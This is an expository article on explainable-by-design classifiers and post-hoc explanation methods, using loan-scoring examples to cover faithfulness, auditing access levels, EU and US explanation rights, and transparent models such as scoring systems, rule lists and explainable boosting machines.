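# Explainable-by-design classifiers and post-hoc explanation of external models

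## The two approaches and the access each one needs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers now learn from past examples, and many become too complicated for anyone to follow how they reach a given answer. Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to give people reasons for such answers. A developer can build a classifier so that the reasons are part of the calculation, or someone can apply a separate method to explain a finished classifier. The first approach requires building the classifier oneself, while the second also works on somebody else's classifier but may misdescribe it.

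### Classifiers, black boxes and explanations

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as a function b that takes a record x of features, such as age or income, and returns a label y, so b(x) = y. A learning algorithm produces b from a dataset of records whose labels are known.

For example, a bank might score loan applications with Model A, which gives 3 points for no missed payments, 2 for a debt ratio (debt repayments as a share of income) below 0.4, and 1 for at least two years in the same job. The bank approves applications that score at least 4 points. An applicant needs to have no missed payments and meet at least one of the other two conditions, because those two add up to only 3 points.

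Anyone at the bank can read Model A. A black box is a classifier that people cannot read, either because its function is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018) makes this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues for using transparent models instead.

Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that has to be both understandable and an accurate proxy for the decision maker. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) find understandability hard to define because it depends on the quirks of human thinking, and concentrate on accuracy. This accuracy is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes.

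Three forms of explanation matter most here. For example, an applicant named Ana has no missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.5 and one year in her job. She scores 3, and Model A rejects her application.

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its part in the prediction. Ana's is 3 for payments, 0 for debt and 0 for employment. These numbers depend on what she is compared with. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that subtracting each feature's average effect from its effect in a linear model gives the Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. If four in five of the bank's applicants have no missed payments, the average score on that item is 2.4, and Ana's clean record is worth +0.6 instead of 3. Both figures are correct, because 3 compares her with an applicant who earns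 no points and +0.6 compares her with the average applicant.

A *rule* states conditions that are enough for the decision. In this example, the rule is to refuse anyone with a debt ratio of 0.4 or more and under two years in the job. It doesn't need to mention missed payments, because nobody who meets those two conditions can score above 3.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input, usually a close one, that receives a different prediction. Ana could cut her debt ratio to 0.39 and score 5, or stay in her job another year and score 4. Dasgupta and colleagues define the counterfactual for x as the nearest x′ with b(x′) ≠ b(x), which leaves open how to measure "nearest". Someone has to decide whether a 0.11 cut in debt ratio is a larger or smaller change than another year of work, and the explanation depends on that decision. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026)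 prefer the term "contrastive explanation" because statisticians who study causes already use "counterfactual" in a slightly different sense.

Different people want different forms of explanation. *HyConEx* (Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues, 2025) also uses the example of a loan, where the bank has to justify its decision by the features that mattered, while the customer wants to know what to change.

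### Built in or added afterwards

A classifier is explainable by design if its explanation uses the same variables and operations that produce its prediction. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a practical test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The interpretable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a similar requirement under the name "nativeness". Both works concern language models, but the test also applies to a points table. Model A passes because, if the bank cuts the 2 points for low debt to 0, applicants with a clean record, low debt and a short time in the job fall from 5 points to 3 and lose their loans.

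A separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation after the model is finished. Often the procedure trains a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original's outputs. Editing the surrogate doesn't change the original's decisions. Surrogates are usually measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which they give the same output as the original. High fidelity doesn't make a surrogate faithful, because it can match nearly every output while using a different calculation.

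The border between the two approaches is not perfectly sharp. *Methods Overview* gives the example of logistic regression, which textbooks class as interpretable by design even though a reader must first convert its coefficients into odds ratios. The test of Gao and colleagues settles most such cases sensibly. Under that test, logistic regression is interpretable by design because its coefficients are on the computation path, and converting them into odds ratios does not change that.

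In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) separate the distinction between explainable-by-design and post-hoc methods from two others that people often confuse with it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single decision. Model A's points table is global and Ana's three numbers are local, but both are explanations by design. A decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label) with thousands of branches is too large for anyone to take in whole, but the path that one applicant follows through it is still short enough to read. Its design therefore provides local explanations but no usable global one.

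Post-hoc methods also differ in what they need from the model. Model-specific methods use its internals, such as the gradients of a neural network, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work with any classifier. The REASONX tool of State and colleagues can be either. It is model-specific when it explains a decision tree directly, and model-agnostic when the user gives it a tree that approximates another classifier, provided the tree's fidelity is high.

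### Where Model A's explanation stops

A second bank owns Model B. It uses the same points and the same threshold, and it also refuses everyone from certain postcodes.

Ben has no missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.3, one year in his job and an address in one of those postcodes. Model A gives him 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 points and approves him, while Model B refuses him. Model A's sum is the complete explanation of its decision, since the model contains nothing else.

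Someone with access only to Model A could not discover the second bank's postcode rule from the model's explanation for Ben. Model A and its explanation would stay the same if the bank dropped the rule, so the explanation carries no information about it. The same applies to any classifier, simple or complex, that explains itself through its own calculation. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (2026), which describes a simulation model with a built-in record of each component's contribution, acknowledges that its approach cannot audit a model that is a free network, because the designers must declare the mechanisms in advance.

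Model A can match Model B on almost every applicant and still give the wrong explanation of its decision about Ben. Suppose 3% of applicants live in the excluded postcodes and Model A would approve half of them. The two models then disagree on 1.5% of applicants, so Model A is a surrogate for Model B with a fidelity of 98.5%. Calculating that fidelity requires Model B's outputs as well as Model A's.

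Model B is nearly as simple as Model A, and to its own bank it is explainable by design. It is a black box to outsiders only because the bank keeps it secret. So whether a classifier is explainable depends partly on how much access a person has to it.

### What each level of access permits

Writers on auditing usually grade access as black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these levels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to a model's weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as white-box, and uses grey-box only for a company that runs another firm's model and holds its logs and prompts but not its weights. Naming the levels by what a person can do is clearer.

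| Access | Typical holder | Explanation by design | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Developer | Yes, by choosing a transparent form | Any method |
| Hold its weights | Owner, or user of a published model | Only if the developer built it in | Any method |
| Query it | Customer, outside researcher, regulator | Only on the owner's word | Model-agnostic methods |
| See one decision | The person it affects | Only on the owner's word | None worth relying on |

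Someone with the weights of a large neural network can read every number in it and still be unable to follow a prediction that takes millions of multiplications. They can apply model-specific explanation methods or train a transparent replacement, but the replacement is a different classifier.

With query access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the parameters or the training data. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, by Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol, describes post-hoc explanation as the only approach compatible with this level of access. It can still achieve a good deal. For example, an auditor who submits Ben's application to Model B twice, changing only the postcode, gets a refusal and then an approval, which confirms a counterfactual by direct test.

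That test works only if the auditor knows that postcode is an input and may submit invented applicants. Guidotti and colleagues raised the questions of whether one knows all the features and whether one can query the model at will or has only a fixed set of decision records, but set them aside because the literature had too little on them. Both questions matter a lot for Model B. An auditor with only a fixed set of records from customers who all live in accepted postcodes cannot distinguish Model B from Model A.

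The amount of detail in the output also matters. If Model B returned its points along with its decision, Ben's file would show 5 points and a refusal, and anyone who knew the threshold would see that some other condition had caused the refusal.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor loses by having only queries. They trained small neural networks as auditors and gave them increasing access to the target model, from its prediction alone to its raw score to its hidden layers. In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, across a population of 1,650 small classifiers. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than the level of access. In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real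 response or its response to some other input, and access to the hidden layers was decisive. Queries therefore seem much more useful for measuring a model's outputs than for detecting whether its owner is faking them. The researchers had trained the small target classifiers themselves, so I would not assume that the exact trade-offs apply to a real bank.

A single decision supports almost no conclusions about the rule behind it. Ben's refusal fits a postcode rule, a threshold of 6 points, or a rule against short employment equally well, and no method can choose among these from one case. Ben can ask the bank for its reasons but cannot check them.

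Outsiders rarely choose how much access they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that third parties who examine the leading AI systems often have only query access, and only at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more restrictive about access.

### Three things called consistency

The word "consistency" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a classifier can satisfy one and fail another.

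*Decision consistency* concerns only the decisions, and requires that cases alike in every permitted respect receive the same one. Model A always meets this requirement if its three features are permitted, because equal inputs give equal sums. Model B violates it if postcode is not a permitted ground, because Ben and an otherwise identical applicant across the postcode boundary form an incoherent pair, meaning two inputs that agree on all permitted features but receive different decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) sets a more demanding standard, that people who are *similar* for the task at hand should receive similar treatment. In its formal version, the difference between two people's outcomes may not exceed the distance between the people. Model A fails this standard because, among applicants with a clean record and a short time in the job, it approves one with a debt ratio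 of 0.39 and refuses one with 0.41.

Lawyers have a version that needs no measure of distance. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a precedent requires the same outcome in any new case that is at least as strong, and a set of decided cases is consistent if none of them violates this rule. Model B fails this test, even without an exact twin, if the bank approved someone with 4 points and refused someone from an excluded postcode who met all three conditions.

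Dasgupta and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that inputs with the same explanation should receive the same prediction. For each input, they measure the probability that another input with the same explanation also receives the same prediction, and then average over all inputs. Suppose 100 applicants to Model B all receive the explanation "no missed payments, debt ratio below 0.4", and the bank approves 90 and refuses 10 because of their postcodes. The measure is 0.9 for each approved applicant and 0.1 for each refused one, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the bank added the postcode to its explanations, the average would rise to 1, although its decisions would be just as inconsistent as before.

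*Stability* concerns only the explanations and covers two checks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls them "continuity" (similar inputs receive similar explanations) and "consistency" (repeated runs on one input give the same result). Bodria and colleagues measure continuity by the largest ratio, within a neighbourhood, of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. A high ratio is not always a fault. If the debt ratio rises from 0.399 to 0.401 and nothing else changes, Model A's attribution for debt drops from 2 points to 0, which gives a ratio of 1,000. This jump is correct because it reflects a jump in the model itself.

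Disagreement between repeated runs is harder to justify. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) measures it as the average distance between the first explanation of an input and later ones, and argues that when these explanations differ widely, any single one is unlikely to be correct. The problem arises with post-hoc methods that rely on random sampling, but not with Model A, whose sum is the same on every run.

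## Deciding who needs the explanation and who controls the model

The choice between building an explainable classifier and explaining a finished one depends mostly on who controls the model, who will receive the explanation, what that person must do with it, and whether a transparent model could replace the existing one. It helps to consider these questions in this order, because an early answer can rule out later options.

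### Control, recipient, purpose and replacement

Only someone who controls the model can choose its form, and control is often split. For example, a bank may buy credit scores from another firm and use them to refuse loans. The bank then has to justify decisions that depend on a calculation it has never seen. Its best chance of getting better access is to negotiate for it in the contract before buying the scores.

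The recipient matters because people differ in what they can check. A developer who gets a wrong post-hoc explanation can rerun the model and discover the mistake, but Ana, the applicant whom Model A refused, can't. An unfaithful explanation therefore does more harm when it goes to a customer than to a developer, and the case for explainability by design is stronger when the recipient is less able to check the explanation.

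The purpose usually decides the matter, and four purposes cover most cases.

For *debugging*, a post-hoc explanation is good enough if it gives the developer a useful lead. If a feature attribution suggests that a model relies on a faulty column of data, the developer can remove the column, retrain the model and see whether the errors stop. A transparent model still saves work, because the developer can correct the faulty part directly.

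*Contesting* a decision requires knowing the model's actual basis for it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can't support this at all, because a person who challenges one is challenging an approximation that a different system produced. This is a good argument against attributions taken from a surrogate, but a much weaker one against a counterfactual tested on the model itself. For example, Model B approves Ben's application when his postcode is changed, and he can use this fact about the model in a complaint.

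*Changing an outcome* requires even less. Ana wants to know what would get her approved, so any counterfactual will do if Model A approves the changed application and she can make the change. The counterfactual can come from the model itself or from an outside search. Timing can matter more than the source, because the bank may replace the model while Ana is adding a year to her employment.

*Certifying* a model means vouching for cases that nobody has tested. An inspector can read Model A's three rules and certify that it doesn't use postcodes. With only query access, the inspector would have to try every postcode, and might still miss a rule that applies only to certain combinations of postcode and income. Certification is therefore easier with a transparent model, or with access to the internals of an opaque one.

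The last question is whether the owner could replace the model. Rudin's case for transparent models assumes that they could, and a lender whose inputs are a few dozen numbers should usually try. Leonelli argues that large language models have removed this option in many settings, since no decision tree can read a letter from a benefits claimant. The paper instead proposes that a language model read the documents and fill in predefined variables such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities linking them, infers the decision from those variables. If the values conflict, the network sends a query back to the language model. A claimant could then dispute a particular variable or link.

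This architecture is a proposal, and Leonelli identifies the translation from text into variables as its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network's reasoning will be transparent but based on a false income. The claimant could at least see and correct the wrong figure, which is an advantage over a refusal that doesn't show the facts it was based on.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

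The law can override these preferences by requiring an explanation from someone who would rather not give one. In the European Union, the main duty comes from its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used, must provide this information.

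The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it supplied also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the rating. Dun & Bradstreet was ordered to explain the assessment because it had produced it, although the operator had refused the contract.

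The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it. A bank therefore couldn't meet this requirement by printing out a decision tree with thousands of branches, even though the printout would disclose the whole model.

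The Court did not rule on post-hoc methods as such, but two parts of its judgment are relevant to them. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation that a post-hoc method can supply. The words "actually applied" mean, in effect, that an explanation must be faithful to the model. A post-hoc explanation should therefore be acceptable when it describes the real model correctly and is simple enough to follow. An explanation of Ben's refusal that left out his postcode would fail, even if it sounded plausible.

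The customer's ability to check the explanation is more limited. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended that she receive the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also recommended that the firm list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require this package of information.

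Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a controller that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see. The Court found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. Under Article 58, data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work. Authorities and courts can therefore see far more than the person affected by the decision.

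The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, including changes to Article 22, which governs automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the Article 22 changes. The proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

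### Article 86 of the AI Act and its start date

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves out many cases in which a person decides with the help of a model. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these. According to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies to decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, a list that includes credit scoring of individuals. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

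The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, owes this explanation. A bank that licenses a scoring model has to explain decisions based on a model it may only be able to query. If the supplier hasn't built in an explanation, the bank must rely on a post-hoc one. Article 86's wording leaves room for this, since it covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision and doesn't mention the procedure "actually applied". The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a stricter reading. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide Article 86 too, and that an explanation has to equip people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC is an advocacy group, but its argument from the purpose of the right closely follows the Court's reasoning.

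The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including those that classify a system as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply, so the most natural reading is that nobody can usefully invoke it before December 2027.

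Some people may have to wait longer because, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, though it would still have duties under the GDPR if its decisions were solely automated.

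Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. For this reason, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, questions how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR, but concludes that it can still be useful. It adds most clearly to the GDPR when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing a score.

None of this lets the applicant inspect or query the model, but the European Parliament and Council clarified what public bodies may see. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can order operators to explain the systems it supervises and give it access to them.

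### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law takes a narrower and older approach. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application owes the applicant its specific, principal reasons, even if another company built the scoring model. The lender can't just report that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

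The commentary accepts several ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and another compares them with the average for applicants who only just passed. These methods can give different reasons, even for a model as simple as Model A. Suppose half of all applicants earn the 2 points for low debt and 60% earn the point for time in the job, so the averages are 1 and 0.6. Ana has zero on both. Compared with all applicants, she is 1 point short on debt and 0.6 short on time in the job, so debt is her main reason. Applicants who only just passed scored exactly 4, which is possible only with a clean record, high debt and at least two years in the job. Compared with them, Ana is level on debt and 1 point short on time in the job, so time in the job is her only reason.

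Both notices describe Model A correctly, and Ana would take different advice from each. Explainability by design guarantees that the numbers come from the model itself, but someone still has to choose the comparison.

A post-hoc explanation can meet the American duty if it is accurate. In a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned that post-hoc methods approximate the model, that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular is guidance, but the regulation itself requires accuracy. The notice gives applicants no right to examine the model. The law leaves that power to the agencies that supervise lenders.

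### The case for more than query access

All three regimes give the affected person an explanation and leave inspection to authorities. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that inspectors need more than query access.

They argue that most systems have far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs will be revealing, so they tend to miss failures that occur only under unusual conditions. For instance, an auditor who doesn't suspect Model B's postcode rule may never vary the postcode. A finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists, but proving that there are none requires further assumptions.

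Queries also test the whole system, so if a company has placed a filter in front of its model, an auditor can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that post-hoc explanations computed from queries often misidentify which features caused an output, and that a dishonest owner can manipulate the explanations to make harmful decisions look acceptable.

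Auditors can gather other kinds of evidence if they have access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. The auditor can query the chatbot and look for a pattern in its answers, but access to the internals also lets them check whether the model's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. If a separate classifier can't recover that information from the internal state, the model is unlikely to be acting on it. Documents and training data can provide simpler evidence. For example, reading one page of the second bank's lending policy would reveal the postcode rule faster than submitting test applications.

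The paper surveys other people's findings, and many of its examples concern neural networks that process images or language. It supports the argument best when the auditor wants to know why a model decides as it does, or whether the owner is staging the answers. The argument is weaker when the auditor only wants to measure the decisions, and the experiments by Goyal and colleagues also suggest this. Casper and colleagues consider deeper access necessary for rigour but not sufficient, and describe the methods for reading a network's internals as imperfect.

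Model owners have reasons to refuse access. Leaked weights or training methods could help competitors, and leaked weights could also enable misuse. Owners also have less respectable reasons, since a thorough audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. They also report that Google, lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

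Model owners can protect their legitimate secrets and still allow audits. They can let auditors run their own analyses through a remote interface that doesn't release the weights. Auditors can also write tests using a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to be run on the real one. For fuller access, they can work on the owner's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could apply to them, as they already do to financial auditors, who see secrets of comparable value. The remote interface is the least settled of these options, because some outputs that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

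The Court of Justice reached a similar compromise in the Dun & Bradstreet case by sending the secret to an authority instead of the customer. This protects the customer only if the authority can understand what it receives. A court can read a points table, but it would need expert help and a lot of time to learn anything from a neural network's weights.

### Whether transparency helps the people who receive it

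The argument so far relies on the assumption that people use a model better when they can see how it works. Experiments only partly support this assumption.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tests how seeing a model's workings affects the way people use it. In preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's predictions. The models were functionally identical, but some participants saw how the model calculated its answer and others saw only its inputs and outputs. The models also showed either two or eight features. Participants who saw a transparent model with two features were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, participants who could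 see its workings were less able to notice and correct it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

That last result is troubling for explainability by design because the explanation these participants saw was completely faithful, showing the actual numbers by which the model multiplied those features. The participants were recruited online and were not professional valuers, so a trained loan officer might do better, but we can't assume that.

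In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared transparent and black-box models in two public-policy settings. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well people thought they understood it. The transparent models had no general advantage. More information about a model sometimes confused people and made them do worse on the tests. The tests measured how well people understood a model, which doesn't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because a person can feel equally comfortable with a true explanation and a false one.

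More engaging explanations may lead people to rely too much on a model. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an interface that let people ask questions about the model. The conversational interface improved understanding and increased trust. People relied too much on the model with both interfaces, and more so when a large language model was added to the conversation. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system.

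All three studies concern people who use a model's advice, such as a loan officer who sees a model's score. They give little guidance about people like Ana and Ben, who want to change or challenge a decision made about them. They do suggest fairly clearly that a bank that expects its loan officers to catch a model's mistakes should plant some mistakes in a trial and count how many the officers catch with and without the explanation.

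## Building a transparent classifier for tabular data and measuring its accuracy cost

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. The main well-tested transparent classifiers for such data are scoring systems, short decision trees, rule lists, and additive models, which have a separate curve for each feature. All can learn directly from real outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid, so they don't have to imitate another model.

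### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. Model A is one, with this formula:

score = 3 × (no missed payments) + 2 × (debt ratio below 0.4) + 1 × (two years or more in the job)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't, and the threshold is 4.

| | Ben (approved) | Ana (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 3 | 3 |
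| Debt ratio below 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Two years or more in the job | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |
| Estimated chance of repaying | 82% | 38% |

The last row also needs a conversion from points to probabilities. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of repayment equals the score minus 3.5. Ben's log-odds are then 1.5, which is a probability of 82%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls a scoring system with such a conversion table a "risk score". Testing a system with a threshold involves measuring its false positive and false negative rates, while a risk score also needs a calibration check to see whether 82% of the people given an 82% probability of repayment do repay.

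People have often built scoring systems by hand. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) points out that most of those in wide use were never optimised for accuracy. The designers of SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, fitted a logistic regression, multiplied its coefficients by 10 and rounded them. Rounding can discard a lot of useful information. Three features whose coefficients are 0.4 just before rounding matter as much together as one feature with 1.2, but all three round to zero.

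A better approach is to search for the best whole numbers directly. Rudin gives this objective:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for person i, yᵢ is +1 if that person repaid and −1 if not, and the points bⱼ must be whole numbers from −10 to 10. The first part is the standard logistic regression loss, which is large when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome. The second part adds a penalty of λ for every feature used. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) describes an earlier version that penalises classification errors instead of using the logistic loss.

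Requiring whole-number coefficients makes the problem hard, because a solver can't approach the answer through small, continuous adjustments. Rudin reports that a specialised algorithm, RiskSLIM, finds optimal or nearly optimal scores within minutes for a moderate number of features. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a quicker algorithm, which first finds a pool of good sparse models with decimal coefficients, then tries many multipliers on each model before rounding. In the example above, multiplying by 2.5 turns each 0.4 into 1, so rounding loses nothing. The algorithm rounds the coefficients one after another in a way that keeps the loss low, and gives the user the whole pool to choose from.

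### Decision trees and rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. Model A's decisions fit into four lines:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the debt ratio is below 0.4, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has at least two years in the job, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

This list agrees with the points table on every possible applicant, but its explanations are different. Ben stops at line 2, so his time in the job isn't used, whereas the points table includes it and gives him 0 for it. Ana reaches line 4, so her explanation has to include the earlier lines that did not apply to her. This is easy to follow with four lines but would be tedious with forty. A decision tree works similarly, except that its tests branch, and its explanation is the path from the first test to the final label.

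Rudin's objective for both forms is the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus λ times its size, measured in rules or leaves. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, an extra rule has to remove at least 10 errors to avoid making the objective worse.

Older algorithms such as CART build a tree greedily, choosing the best single test at each point without looking ahead. This can fail badly when features are predictive only in combination. Suppose borrowers with irregular incomes repay flexible loans and default on fixed ones, and borrowers with steady incomes do the opposite. If the groups are equal in size, neither feature predicts repayment on its own, so a greedy search has no basis for testing either. Greedy methods can also produce needlessly large models. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate.

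Newer algorithms search for the best model overall and save time by ruling out large groups of candidates at once. Suppose the best rule list so far has an objective of 0.12. A list whose first two rules misclassify 11% of the training cases has an objective of at least 0.13, because later rules can't change the predictions for cases that earlier rules have decided. The algorithm can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules. CORELS, an algorithm of this type, took under a minute to find a provably optimal three-rule list for predicting rearrest, using data from Broward County, Florida.

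Optimal trees are harder to find because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that greedy search is good enough near the leaves. Their method searches carefully only in the upper part of the tree, and runs orders of magnitude faster than fully optimal methods with negligible loss of performance.

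### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Points tables and short rule lists have cliffs, such as Model A's jump at a debt ratio of 0.4, where the real risk surely changes little. A generalised additive model replaces each jump with a curve:

log-odds of repayment = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is a function of one feature, and fⱼₖ is an optional function of a pair. If every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pairs, the model is a logistic regression. If every fⱼ has a single step and whole-number heights, it is a risk score.

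The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the best-known modern version of the generalized additive model. Its training algorithm fits a very small tree to the model's remaining errors using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of that tree to the feature's function, and then does the same for each of the other features in turn. After thousands of rounds, it adds up the trees for each feature, which gives a step function fine enough to look like a curve. It then looks for the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors most and fits a function to each pair.

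The graphs are the explanation. For each applicant, the bank reads one number from each graph, and the numbers add up exactly to the log-odds. The software centres each curve on its average, so each contribution compares the applicant with the average applicant. American lenders may use this comparison, among others, to select reasons for a refusal. Pair terms are harder to interpret. If debt and employment jointly lower Ana's score by 0.5, the model doesn't determine how much of that is due to debt.

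### Rudin's two claims

Rudin's case for using transparent models instead of explaining black boxes depends on two claims. The first is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell whether it is right in a particular case.

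An explanatory model can closely match a classifier's outputs and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin argues that this didn't follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such tools use. Race could therefore help to predict the scores even if COMPAS didn't use it.

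The claim is convincing for explanations that stand in for a whole model, but it doesn't apply to narrower statements such as Ben's tested counterfactual about his postcode. Rudin's separate objections to counterfactuals, including that the smallest change differs from person to person, concern their usefulness more than their truth. The claim also has less force for outsiders. A model's owner can replace it with a perfect transparent copy, but Ben would still have to deal with the bank's original.

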